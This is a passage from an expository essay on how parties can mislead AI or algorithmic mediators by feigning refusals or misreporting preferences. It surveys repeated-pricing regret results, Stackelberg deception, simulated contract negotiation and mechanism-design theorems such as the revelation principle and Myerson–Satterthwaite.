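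The mediator in this example assumes that every refusal is sincere. A more careful one could work out which firms would feign refusal and allow for it. If *D* is 1, firms with thresholds up to 60 refuse the first price. The average threshold is then 40 among firms that refuse and 80 among those that accept, so the mediator sets the later price at 30 after a refusal and 50 after an acceptance. Its estimates are right on average, but the gap between the two prices is still 20, so the same firms still gain by refusing.

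Once *D* reaches 3, almost no firm accepts the first price. The mediator then learns nothing from a refusal and proposes 40 again. A firm that did accept would reveal a threshold near 100 and would pay 60 from then on. The parties lose the first month's deal even though the mediator correctly accounts for the firms' strategy.

Economists call a related problem the ratchet effect. A regulator that raises a firm's target after a good year gives the firm a reason to avoid good years.

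### What a learner loses over many rounds

Research on repeated pricing gives general results about this kind of manipulation. In the basic model, a seller offers the same buyer a take-it-or-leave-it price in each of *T* rounds and learns from her answers. Online advertising is a typical case. Automated exchanges auction the space on web pages, but many auctions attract only one bidder, so the space sells only if that bidder meets the publisher's minimum price. The same advertiser may want thousands of such spaces a day.

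Designers of learning algorithms normally aim for low regret, which is the gap between what the learner earned and what the best fixed price would have earned in hindsight. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) shows why this measure is misleading when the buyer is strategic. Suppose a buyer whose threshold is 80 accepts only prices below 5. The algorithm finds that higher prices earn nothing and settles just under 5, and the faster it learns, the sooner it does so. Its regret is tiny, because no fixed price would have earned more from a buyer who behaved this way.

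They therefore defined strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what an honest buyer would have paid:

Regret = *T* · *p*\* · Pr(*v* ≥ *p*\*) − E[Σ *a*ₜ*p*ₜ]

The buyer's threshold is *v*, and *p*\* is the fixed price that would earn the seller the most if the seller knew the distribution of *v* and the buyer answered honestly. In round *t* the seller asks *p*ₜ, and *a*ₜ is 1 if the buyer accepts and 0 if she refuses. She knows the algorithm and answers to maximise her total gain. If her threshold never changes, *p*\* equals *v* and the first term is *T* · *v*.

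The buyer may care less about later rounds. A gain in round *t* is multiplied by a weight γₜ, which never rises from one round to the next. Amin and colleagues call the sum of these weights the buyer's horizon, *T*γ. For the firm that buys machines, the horizon is *D* + 1, because the first purchase has a weight of 1.

Their main negative result is that, whatever algorithm the seller uses, its strategic regret against some buyer is at least *T*γ/12, on a scale where thresholds run from 0 to 1. If that buyer doesn't discount the future, her horizon *T*γ equals the number of rounds *T*, and the seller loses at least a twelfth of the highest possible threshold per round on average, however long the series lasts. So the seller's strategic regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds only if the buyer's horizon does too, which requires her to discount. When she discounts heavily enough,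 some pricing algorithms achieve this by making feigned rejection unattractive.

The proof turns the whole series into a single sale. In that sale, the seller asks the buyer for her threshold and simulates how a buyer with that threshold would best respond to the algorithm over all *T* rounds. The seller then draws one round at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights γₜ, and carries out its result. The buyer can't gain by misstating her threshold, because if she reports it truthfully, the simulated answers are already the best ones for her. The single sale is therefore incentive compatible, and any limit on what such a sale can earn also limits what the learning algorithm can earn.

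To derive one such limit, suppose the buyer's threshold is either 50 or 100, and a buyer at 50 gets the machine with probability *q*. She pays at most 50*q* on average, so the seller falls short of her threshold by at least 50(1 − *q*). A buyer at 100 could claim to be at 50 and keep a surplus of at least 50*q*, so an incentive-compatible sale must leave her at least that much, and the seller falls short of her threshold by at least 50*q*. The two shortfalls add up to at least 50, so one of them is at least 25, a quarter of the highest threshold. This is a larger shortfall than the twelfth in the theorem, which rests on a bound that Amin and colleagues call loose.

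A seller can still learn the buyer's threshold by setting prices at random, without regard to her answers. She then has no reason to lie, and her answers soon reveal her threshold. But once the seller starts to use that information, her answers affect later prices, and she has a reason to lie again.

Richer feedback doesn't remove the problem. In *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, Zuo (2026) let the seller offer several contracts at once, such as full service at one price and reduced service at a lower one. If the buyer is short-sighted, a single choice from a well-designed menu reveals the threshold. If the buyer plans ahead, menus do somewhat better than single prices, but regret still cannot fall below a fixed fraction of the buyer's horizon.

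Zuo also proved that, with a single buyer, learning from choices and asking directly are equivalent. A seller can convert any learning algorithm that uses menus into a rule that asks the buyer for her threshold at the start and makes it best for her to answer honestly, with the same revenue. The reverse conversion also loses no revenue. A mediator therefore gains no protection just by watching what parties do and ignoring what they say. Zuo also recalls a known result that when both sides discount the future equally, the seller does best to charge the same price in every round, without learning.

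### When the learner cannot promise how it will learn

Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces an algorithm and sticks to it. The operator of an AI mediator may find that promise hard to keep, since it will want to retrain the system as new data arrive. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller who can't commit and sets whatever price looks best in each round. In one equilibrium the paper describes from earlier work, the seller gives the good away every round if the buyer's threshold might be as low as zero, the series has no end, and each round counts for at least half as much as the one before.

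That forecast assumes that every buyer plans ahead. Patel and colleagues added naive buyers, who accept any price below their threshold without thinking about later ones. With only two rounds, naive buyers can hurt the seller even though they never try to manipulate it. They make a feigned rejection more convincing, because a refusal might now come from a naive buyer with a low threshold. In the main example, where thresholds are spread evenly, if no more than about 63% of buyers plan ahead, the seller does best to start with a high price and then lower it. Above that share, the seller does best to start low and then raise the price.

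Naive buyers help the seller in an endless series, because the giveaway equilibrium disappears if there are any. Patel and colleagues found other equilibria in which the seller learns about the buyer and earns a substantial fraction of what it could earn with a binding promise. That fraction doesn't depend on how many buyers are naive. These equilibria also exist when every buyer plans ahead, but they then fail some technical tests that the giveaway equilibrium passes. The theory alone therefore doesn't determine how much a mediator without a fixed policy would lose.

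### When both sides can refuse

A mediator and a seller have different goals. The seller wants revenue, so it loses whenever the buyer pays less than her threshold. A mediator whose only goal was to reach deals could propose 20 every month in the earlier example. The firm would always accept, so none of the surplus of 60 would be lost, but the firm would get all of it.

The pricing results matter when the mediator wants the seller's share to depend on how much the buyer can afford. Suppose two firms value later months as much as the current one, and one will pay at most 60 and the other at most 100. If the seller will accept 20, an even split would charge them 40 and 60. But the second firm can copy the first firm's answers in every round and also pay 40. The mediator can charge the second firm more only by giving the first firm fewer deals.

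The seller in the pricing model also has no reason to refuse, since it sets the price itself. In mediation, either side can refuse a proposal it finds acceptable. Suppose the same buyer and seller meet four times and value later meetings as much as the first. Their true thresholds are still 80 and 20, but the mediator knows only that the buyer's is between 20 and 100 and the seller's is between 0 and 80. It first proposes 50, midway between the averages of the two ranges. If only the buyer refuses, the averages fall to 35 for the buyer and 25 for the seller, and the mediator proposes 30 from then on. If only the seller refuses, it proposes 70 from then on. The table shows the buyer's total surplus, then the seller's.

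| | Seller accepts 50 | Seller refuses 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer accepts 50 | 120 and 120 | 30 and 150 |
| Buyer refuses 50 | 150 and 30 | 0 and 0, or 90 and 90 |

The payoffs in the last cell, where both sides refuse, depend on how the mediator responds. If it takes both refusals as truthful, it concludes that the buyer can't pay more than 50 and the seller can't take less, so it gives up and both get nothing. Each side then wants to refuse only if it expects the other to accept. If the mediator instead tries 50 again and both accept, each gets 90 over the remaining three meetings. Refusing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so both refuse, lose the first deal and end up at the price they could have had from the start.

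Ma and colleagues point to work showing that when the same traders meet repeatedly and are patient enough, they can trade efficiently despite the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved for a single meeting. Payments need to balance only over the whole series, so a loss in one period can be made up in another. Patience can therefore help in two-sided trade, whereas in the pricing model it only makes the buyer harder to learn from. A mediator that suggests terms one deal at a time may not be able to arrange payments that balance across deals.

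Patel and colleagues note that if a buyer's threshold is drawn afresh each period, a seller who can commit may capture nearly all the surplus. The total of the thresholds over many periods is fairly predictable, even though the individual ones are not, so the seller can in effect charge for the whole series. The seller cannot do this when the buyer's threshold stays the same.

Much of the research on learning to set prices for two sides leaves out feigned rejection. *Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation* (2025) describes the usual model, in which a new buyer and a new seller arrive in every round. They have nothing to gain from misleading the broker because they will be gone when it uses what it has learned. Users who return to the same mediator can gain from misleading it. Amin and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers who return to the same search auctions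 bid strategically, and that this reduces the seller's revenue.

### Acting as a different party

A party that feigns consistently acts as if it had different preferences. Researchers have studied this in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. A leader who doesn't know the follower's preferences can try to learn them from its responses. A mediator with a known rule for turning the parties' decisions into proposals is in much the same position.

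*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ranger who can patrol one of two conservation areas while a poacher picks one to attack. The poacher loses 1 if they meet. At some times of year a successful attack is worth 3 in the first area and 1/3 in the second, and at other times it is worth 1 in both. The ranger doesn't know which payoffs apply and tries to learn this from the poacher's behaviour.

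If the first area is more valuable, the ranger's best plan is to patrol it three quarters of the time, which leaves an honest poacher with an average gain of zero. But if the poacher always acts as though both areas were worth the same, the ranger divides her time equally, and he then attacks the valuable area and gains 1 on average. In other examples by Gan and colleagues, a leader who ignores such deception can lose almost everything she would have earned by accounting for it.

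The ranger can defend herself against this deception with little loss. When the poacher acts as though the areas were worth the same, she still divides her time almost equally, but spends very slightly more of it in the first area. A poacher who really valued them equally would now attack the second. A deceptive poacher must do the same to keep up the pretence, and he does worse there than he would by being honest. If both situations are equally likely, this policy earns the ranger 0.2475 on average, compared with 0 if she ignores deception and 0.25 if the poacher never deceived her.

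Finding such a policy is much harder in general. Gan and colleagues proved that even approximating the leader's best policy is NP-hard when the follower could be any of many types, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. With a small, fixed number of types, the leader can compute the best policy efficiently.

The follower's problem is easier. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, allowed the follower to imitate any preferences. They proved that it can compute the false payoffs that serve it best in time polynomial in the size of the game. By misreporting, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does.

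In one of their examples, the leader earns something only if both players choose their first action, while the follower would like her to choose her second. The follower also has a safe option. If that option is worth 0.1 to him, she can choose her first action up to 90% of the time before he prefers the safe option, which leaves him with 0.1. If he acts as though it were worth 1, she has to give up her first action completely, so he gets 1 and she gets nothing. A party that exaggerates the value of its fallback to a mediator does much the same, except that the follower never has to state a figure.

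The limit set by the maximin value gives a mediator little protection, because any party can refuse every proposal and the mediator can therefore guarantee only that there is no deal. Armstrong reached much the same conclusion about false statements by a liar who knows the other side's preferences. Checking the party's decisions for consistency won't help much either, because Birmpas and colleagues showed that the follower can always choose responses that fit a set of preferences someone could really have.

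The follower in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* has advantages that a real party may lack. He knows the leader's payoffs, and only the final outcome counts, so he loses nothing by responding falsely while she is learning. The firm that refused a price of 40 lost a surplus of 40 before it gained anything. The paper shows how much a party could gain if it lost nothing by lying, and the pricing results show what happens when it loses deals by lying.

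Deception can occasionally help both sides. Gan and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower pretends to like mutual cooperation more than he does. This reassures the leader, who then cooperates, and each player loses 1 instead of 2. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) describes another case, in which the follower's manipulation happens to offset a bias in the leader's own estimates. In both cases the follower lies for his own benefit and the leader gains only by luck, so neither is a reason to welcome misreporting.

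Some learning systems still assume that the follower answers honestly. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) describes a leader who gives up part of her payoff to influence the follower and learns from his responses how much to offer. The paper acknowledges that a follower who also learns could reject some offers to get better ones. In experiments, people have done something similar when they knew their decisions were training an AI.

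### Refusals over a single draft

A party can gain from feigned rejection even in a single negotiation. A buyer who needs only one machine can refuse a price of 40 in the hope that the mediator will return with 25. She would gain 55 instead of 40, so refusing is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of that second proposal is above 73%. When the deal has many clauses, the mediator may propose hundreds of drafts, and each refusal affects which draft it proposes next.

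Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, simulated such a search based on single-text negotiation, a method from human mediation in which the mediator keeps revising one draft in response to the parties' criticism. Their contract had 100 possible clauses, each either in or out, which gives about 10³⁰ versions. Each of two software agents had a random value between −1 and 1 for every pair of clauses, and its utility was the sum of the values for pairs in which both clauses were included. The effect of adding a clause on an agent's utility therefore depended on which other clauses were in the contract.

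The mediator began with a random contract. It then repeatedly switched one clause in or out and asked each agent to vote on the change. If both accepted, the changed draft became the new starting point. Otherwise the mediator went back to the last draft that both had accepted and tried another change.

Klein and colleagues compared hill-climbers, which accepted a draft only if it was better for them than the last accepted one, with annealers, which also accepted some losses. An annealer agreed to a draft that lowered its utility by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/*τ*), where *τ* is a "temperature" that falls as the negotiation goes on. It accepts a loss of 5 about 61% of the time at a temperature of 10, but less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1, when it behaves almost like a hill-climber. The name comes from simulated annealing, a search method that accepts temporary setbacks to avoid getting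 stuck at a mediocre solution.

The table shows, as a percentage, how close each agent came to its best possible contract, with the first agent's result first. The figure in brackets is the same measure for the agents' combined utility.

| | Second agent hill-climbs | Second agent anneals |
|---|---|---|
| First agent hill-climbs | 73 and 74 (86) | 99 and 51 (86) |
| First agent anneals | 51 and 99 (86) | 84 and 84 (98) |

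Two annealers got 84% each, while two hill-climbers got 73% and 74%, because the annealers could accept worse drafts on the way to much better ones. But an annealer paired with a hill-climber kept conceding while the hill-climber conceded nothing, and the annealer ended with only 51%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent does better by hill-climbing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both annealed.

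A hill-climber truthfully reports that the new draft is worse for it than the last one. But it will turn down a draft that is far better than no deal, which pulls the search towards its own favourite contracts, as a feigned rejection would. The damage depends on how the clauses interact. A companion paper, *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003), reports that two hill-climbers reached 98% of the best combined result when the value of each clause was independent of the others, and 87% when it was not.

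An agent can defend itself by starting as an annealer and switching to hill-climbing if the other side never gives way, but the switch came too late to avoid a loss. It took several hundred proposals to tell the two kinds of agent apart, and the agents secured 40% to 60% of the final combined utility in the first hundred. In simulations that reported raw utility, an annealer earned 180 against a hill-climber, an agent that switched earned 340, and one that hill-climbed from the start earned 400. Two agents that both used the switching strategy earned 550 each, and neither could have gained by hill-climbing from the start. Two hill-climbers also had no reason to change. Annealers that started at a low temperature avoided exploitation, but their combined result was barely better than that of two hill-climbers.

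### A mediator that makes the concessions itself

Klein and colleagues solved this first dilemma by moving the annealing into the mediator. The agents could reject every change that left them worse off, but the mediator sometimes kept working on a draft that one or both had rejected, though less often as the negotiation went on. This way, neither agent had to risk conceding more than the other.

With plain yes-or-no votes, this worked clearly worse than two annealing agents. The researchers therefore let the agents mark each vote as strong or weak. A strong acceptance counted 1, a weak acceptance 0, a weak rejection −1 and a strong rejection −2. The mediator adopted any draft with a total of zero or more, so one agent's strong acceptance could override the other's weak rejection. The combined result rose to about 99% of the best possible. Finer grades of vote did not improve it further.

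Agents can also misreport the strength of their votes. An agent that marked every vote as strong could override the other's weak rejections, while its own rejections were always too strong to override. Against an honest agent, it got 93% of the value of its best contract, while the honest agent got 66% of its own. Two honest agents got 84% each, and two exaggerators got 81% each. Each agent did better by exaggerating whatever the other did, so they again faced a prisoner's dilemma, though they lost less from it than before.

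A cap on strong votes didn't solve the problem. A low cap discarded useful information, and a high cap let an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end and use them all at once. A running limit on overrides did work. The mediator counted how often each agent had overridden the other and never let either get more than three ahead. The table compares the two mediators, again with the first agent's percentage first.

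| | Simple annealing mediator | Mediator that limits overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 84 and 84 | 84 and 84 |
| First exaggerates, second honest | 93 and 66 | 78 and 81 |
| Both exaggerate | 81 and 81 | 79 and 79 |

Under the limit, an agent does better by being honest whether or not the other exaggerates. Because overrides are scarce, an agent that exaggerates uses up many of them on drafts that hardly matter to it, while an honest agent uses them mostly where it has a lot to gain. The limit did little harm, since two honest agents still reached 98% of the best combined result. The pattern was the same when agents exaggerated at random or only near the end.

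This evidence covers only the kinds of exaggeration that Klein and colleagues tried. They do not prove that honesty is always best, and they say a proof will probably require new methods. An agent that knew the rule and planned its votes around it might still benefit from lying, for example by marking only its medium-sized gains as strong. The agents' preferences were also random and relatively easy to search, and real contracts may be harder.

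Klein and colleagues note that a biased mediator could favour one side by ignoring votes. The mediator can also adopt drafts that a party has rejected, so the search could end with a contract that leaves someone worse off than their fall-back. To guarantee voluntary participation, the parties would need a final vote on the finished draft, which would give them one more chance to hold out for better terms.

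Each run took 2,500 proposals, far more than people would sit through, partly because the mediator changed clauses at random without learning what the agents wanted. A version without a mediator, in which the agents took turns suggesting changes, rolled dice and spent tokens on overrides, needed about 200 exchanges and did just as well. An AI mediator could also save time by using its acceptance models to predict most of the votes. But it would learn from a false vote, which would then affect its score for every later draft, and that influence wouldn't count towards a limit on overrides.

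## What mechanism design proves about honest reporting

Klein and colleagues found in simulations that the limit on overrides made exaggeration unprofitable, but they could not prove that it would also defeat cleverer lies. Proofs of that kind come from mechanism design, a branch of economics that starts with the behaviour a designer wants and works out which rules would make that behaviour the parties' best choice. Mechanism design shows that a mediator can always make honesty each side's best choice, though usually only by giving up some deals that both sides would have liked.

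### A mediator that exaggerates for the parties

The basic result is the revelation principle, which states that for any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure, however much the parties lie in it, a mediator can produce the same outcomes with a rule under which everyone does best to report honestly. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) explains this through a trustworthy mediator who hears each party in confidence. The mediator works out which lies the parties would have told in the original procedure, runs the procedure on those lies and recommends the result. A party gains nothing by lying to this mediator, because the mediator already uses the lie that is best for that party.

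The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits Allan Gibbard with the first version of the revelation principle, in 1973, and lists five papers, published between 1977 and 1981, that extended it independently. Because of this principle, a researcher can find out what any procedure could achieve by searching only among rules that ask for honest reports.

For example, the honest equivalent of Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed offers is a mediator that asks for both thresholds, calculates the exaggerated offers itself and proposes the price halfway between them. On a scale of 0 to 100, that price is the sum of the thresholds divided by three, plus 16.7. The mediator proposes a deal only if the buyer's threshold is at least 25 above the seller's. Each side does best to tell this mediator the truth if it expects the other to do the same.

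The honest version creates no more surplus than the dishonest one. If the buyer reports 50 and the seller reports 30, the reports show that a price of 40 would suit both, but the mediator still must not propose a trade. If the parties expected it to propose 40 in this case, they would no longer have a reason to report honestly.

The principle therefore assumes a mediator that commits to following its rule even when another outcome looks better after the reports are in. This assumption is hard for an AI mediator to meet because its search procedure is designed to find deals that both sides prefer to no deal, its operator may change the model at any time, and the parties can't easily check what it would have done with other reports.

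The principle also assumes that the reports are used only to apply the rule. This fails for the firm that buys a machine every month if the mediator uses the firm's reported threshold to set later prices. Treating the whole series of purchases as one large rule restores the principle, but the mediator must then commit to all its future proposals at the start. Finally, the principle assumes that the parties play the equilibrium the designer intends. Crawford drops this assumption in his analysis of people who reason only one or two steps ahead.

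### What honesty costs in a small example

In an example from Myerson's lecture, the seller's threshold is equally likely to be 0 or 80, and the buyer's is equally likely to be 100 or 20, independent of the seller's. A seller at 0 and a buyer at 100 are eager, since they would trade at almost any price, while a seller at 80 and a buyer at 20 are reluctant. Myerson compares a mediator that splits the difference with one whose plan gives both sides an incentive to report honestly.

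| Seller's and buyer's thresholds | Splitting the difference | Honest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | Price of 50 | Price of 50 |
| 0 and 20 | Price of 10 | Price of 20, five times in six |
| 80 and 100 | Price of 90 | Price of 80, five times in six |
| 80 and 20 | No deal | No deal |

When the mediator splits the difference, an honest eager seller gets 10 or 50 with equal probability, an average of 30. If he claims to be reluctant, he loses the sale to a reluctant buyer but gets 90 from an eager one, an average of 45. The honest plan gives him a better price when he admits to being eager, and it makes claiming reluctance riskier because the mediator proposes nothing one time in six. Honesty and lying now both earn him an average of 33.3, so he has no reason to lie. But under this plan, a twelfth of all meetings end without a deal that both sides would have liked.

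This plan depends on confidentiality. If the seller already knew that the buyer was eager when he made his report, he could claim to be reluctant and expect 66.7 instead of 50. An AI mediator that talks to both sides over several rounds could reveal the buyer's eagerness through its questions or drafts.

Myerson (1977), in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, a working paper published in a journal in 1979, had already applied the revelation principle to the choice among such plans. The ordinary Nash solution takes the reported preferences as true. Myerson first collected all the plans under which honest reporting is in each party's interest, then applied a version of the Nash solution to that set. In this version, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten devised, each threshold a party might have counts as a separate player, weighted by how likely it is.

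The honest plan in the table leaves reluctant parties with no surplus, so the product is zero. Among symmetric plans of this type in which nobody trades at a loss, the product is highest when an eager party concedes everything to a reluctant one, at a price of 0 or 100, and the mediator proposes that deal only half the time. Reluctant parties then expect a surplus of 5 and eager ones 25. The share of meetings that miss a good deal rises from a twelfth to a quarter, and the average total surplus falls from 33.3 to 30. The mediator therefore has to give up more deals to be fair to reluctant parties while keeping reports honest.

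### Why some good deals must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that the problem is general. Suppose the two thresholds are independent, each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a deal is worthwhile. Suppose also that the parties care only about their average gain. Then any rule that makes honesty each party's best response to the other's honesty, leaves each expecting to do at least as well as its fall-back, and uses no outside money will fail to bring about some worthwhile deals.

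The proof calculates how much surplus the rule must leave each party to keep that party honest. Suppose both thresholds are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rule arranges every worthwhile deal. A buyer with threshold *v* trades with probability *v*, the share of sellers with lower thresholds. A buyer whose threshold is higher by a small amount ε could report *v* and get the same deals on the same terms, each worth ε more to her than to the buyer at *v*. To keep her honest, the rule must therefore give her an expected surplus at least ε*v* higher than that buyer's. Adding up these steps from 0 shows that a buyer with threshold *v* must have an expected surplus of at least *v*²/2.

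For a buyer at 0.8, that is 0.32. The worthwhile deals between her and a randomly chosen seller also create an average surplus of 0.32, so the rule must give her all of it. By the same argument, a seller at 0.2 must expect 0.32, which is all the surplus his deals create on average. Averaged over all thresholds, the rule must give each side 1/6, or 1/3 in total, but the deals create only 1/6, so someone else has to supply the missing 1/6.

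For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite give the smallest subsidy as an integral over the range where the thresholds overlap:

Subsidy = ∫ (1 − *F*(*t*)) *G*(*t*) d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the probability that the buyer's threshold is below *t*, and *G*(*t*) is the same probability for the seller's. The expression inside the integral is the chance that both would accept a price of *t*. With evenly spread thresholds it is (1 − *t*)*t*, and the integral from 0 to 1 is again 1/6.

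This result also applies to a more capable mediator, because the proof doesn't limit how well the mediator can calculate. Information that the parties can't influence, such as market data, does help because it narrows the ranges. If such data put the buyer's value between 0.4 and 1 and the seller's between 0 and 0.6, the subsidy falls to about 0.14, while the average surplus rises to about 0.40. If they put the buyer's value above 0.5 and the seller's below it, a price of 0.5 always works without a subsidy. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, likewise restates the impossibility as holding when the gains from trade are uncertain.

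Other assumptions may fail in real disputes too. If one party's threshold is a clue to the other's, a buyer who copies another buyer's report no longer expects the same deals as that buyer, and the steps in the proof change. The impossibility result can also fail when thresholds can take only a few values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller at 1 or 4 and a buyer at 0 or 3, where a price of 2 produces every deal that would benefit both. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade is possible if the parties are averse enough to risk, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. None of this gives a mediator a general method, because it would have to know which of these conditions held for the two parties.

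The theorem requires only that each party expect to gain before learning what the other has reported. A mediator in practice faces a stricter condition, because a party can also refuse the actual proposal once it sees it.

### Four rules compared

The table compares four ways of handling the evenly spread thresholds. The surplus is an average over all meetings, including those where no deal is worthwhile.

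| Rule | Chance of a deal | Expected surplus | Outside subsidy | When honesty is a best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile deal, with honesty taken for granted | 1/2 | 1/6 (0.167) | None | No guarantee |
| Every worthwhile deal, with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments | 1/2 | 1/6 (0.167) | 1/6 | Whatever the other side does |
| Best rule without a subsidy | 9/32 | 9/64 (0.141) | None | If the other side is honest |
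| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 (0.125) | None | Whatever the other side does |

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, each party's payment depends only on what the others report. In the sale of a machine, the buyer pays the seller's reported threshold and the seller receives the buyer's. If the buyer reports 80 and the seller reports 20, the buyer pays 20, the seller receives 80 and the mediator adds the missing 60. The buyer's report decides whether she gets the machine but can't change the price she pays for it, so she does best to report the truth. *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014), a LessWrong post, applies the same idea to two people deciding whether to have a room painted for 300 dollars. If one values it at 200 and the other at 180, they pay 120 and 100, which leaves 80 dollars of the bill uncovered.

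On average, the operator would pay a subsidy equal to the entire surplus from the sale. The subsidy would also give the parties a reason to collude. If they agreed to report 100 and 0 instead of 80 and 20, the buyer would pay nothing, the seller would receive 100, and together they would get another 40 from the operator.

The operator could recover the subsidy, on average, by charging each side an entry fee of 1/12. But a buyer with a threshold of 0.3 expects to gain only 0.045 before the fee, so she would stay away, as would any buyer with a threshold below about 0.41. Myerson and Satterthwaite note the same weakness in an earlier rule by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, which needs no subsidy but leaves some parties expecting a loss. The fee could work if people signed up before they knew their thresholds, for example through a clause in a long-term supply contract. At that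 stage each side expects to gain 1/6 per dispute, twice the fee, so both would agree to pay it.

The best rule without a subsidy is the honest version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed offers. Myerson and Satterthwaite explain why this rule has to give up the deals with the smallest gains. When the two sides' thresholds are evenly spread, the gap between them would average 1/3 if every worthwhile deal went through, but it must average at least 1/2 across the deals made under any unsubsidised rule.

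All these figures assume that the mediator aims to create surplus for the parties. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi et al., 2024) examines a broker that maximises its own profit by charging the buyer more than it pays the seller. With the same thresholds, this broker arranges a deal only if the gap is at least 1/2. The expected surplus halves to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of that. For some other distributions, the parties and the broker together get almost none of the possible surplus. An operator that takes a margin on each deal therefore has a reason to block deals that would benefit both sides, even when everyone is honest.

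### Honesty whatever the other side does

The best unsubsidised rule is incentive compatible only in the weak sense, which requires each party to believe that the other is honest and to agree with the mediator about how thresholds are distributed. Two strangers talking to an AI mediator may not meet either requirement. Rules with the strong form of incentive compatibility avoid these requirements, but Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that posted prices are, as Ma and colleagues put it, essentially the only such rules that also balance the budget and respect voluntary participation.

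For honesty to be the buyer's best choice whatever the seller reports, the price she pays can't depend on her own report. If it did, she would choose whichever report brought the lowest price. Her price can therefore depend only on the seller's report, and by the same reasoning, the price the seller receives can depend only on the buyer's. When the budget balances in every deal, the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, so that price can't depend on either report. The mediator may draw the price at random, as long as the draw doesn't depend on what the parties reported.

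With evenly spread thresholds, this extra safety reduces the expected surplus by 1/64 of a unit, or one ninth of what the best unsubsidised rule achieves. The mediator also doesn't have to find the ideal price. A price of *p* yields an expected surplus of *p*(1 − *p*)/2, so a price of 0.3 or 0.7 still yields 0.105. More generally, Hajiaghayi and colleagues derive the known result that any price acceptable to at least half of sellers and at least half of buyers secures at least half of the surplus from all worthwhile deals.

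Under this result, a learning mediator can still use data on other people's disputes to set a price that the two parties in front of it can't influence. It can't adjust the price to their own statements or earlier refusals without giving up the guarantee. That rules out the personal acceptance models that make an AI mediator attractive. An operator can't provide both a tailored price and complete safety from lying unless it also pays a subsidy or can force people to take part.

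### Deals with several terms

A posted price has no obvious counterpart in a deal with several terms, where the mediator aims to give each side what it values most. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, consider two people dividing food and athletic supplies. One of them either wants both goods intensely and prefers the athletic supplies, or wants both mildly and prefers the food. A mediator that maximised total benefit would give this person nearly everything in the first case and very little in the second, so the person would always claim to want both intensely.

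To prevent this, the mediator has to make that claim less attractive to a liar. It can do so by attaching to the claim a bundle with too much athletic equipment and too little food, which hurts the honest claimant relatively little but puts off a liar who prefers food. Pratt and Zeckhauser proved that when the mediator has to make lying less attractive, the best plan usually includes some deals that both sides would like to change afterwards.

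Both sides would then gain from trading some of the equipment for food, but if they expect to renegotiate, the distortion no longer deters misreporting. The plan therefore needs a binding promise not to reopen the deal. An AI mediator that keeps revising a draft as long as both sides can gain violates this requirement. Each revision is sensible once the parties have reported their preferences, but expecting such revisions gives them a reason to misreport.

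### Choosing among whole texts

When a mediator asks people to rank complete drafts, as the Habermas Machine does, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. It covers rules that pick one of three or more options without using chance, when every option can win and people may rank the options in any order. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting under such a rule, the rule always picks one particular person's favourite. Any such rule that gives more than one person a say can therefore be manipulated. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites the theorem as a reason not to expect too much from mechanism design.

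The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses to combine rankings, is no exception. Suppose four people rank three drafts.

| Person | True ranking |
|---|---|
| Mia | A, B, C |
| Noah | C, A, B |
| Omar | B, C, A |
| Petra | B, A, C |

A ties with B and with C, two votes to two, while B beats C by three to one. Nothing beats A or B, so the method declares them tied, and a coin toss might settle it. Petra can do better by pretending to dislike A, which she finds acceptable, and ranking it last. C then beats A by three to one, and because B beats C by the same margin, the method ranks B above A. Her favourite draft, B, is now certain to win, where a coin toss would have given it an even chance.

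The theorem still applies when a language model drafts the texts. The Habermas Machine predicts rankings from written opinions, so to misreport her ranking, Petra would have to write a paragraph that makes A look unacceptable to her. But Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure in which people's actions determine the outcome, including writing essays and critiques. No procedure that turns opinions into a choice among three or more texts can give every person, whatever their tastes, a response that is always best.

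The theorem doesn't mean that manipulation is easy or common. Petra needed to know how the others would rank the drafts, and in a private process she might only be guessing. Participants have no reason to lie in a majority vote between two options, such as the final choice between the original statement and the revised one. They could still have used their critiques to influence the revision. Restricting the possible preferences can also prevent manipulation. If the drafts differ only in how far they go in one direction, and everyone likes a draft less the further it is from their ideal, the mediator can pick the middle ideal without giving anyone a reason to lie. Posted prices also rely on such a restriction, because every buyer prefers to pay less.

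### Final-offer arbitration

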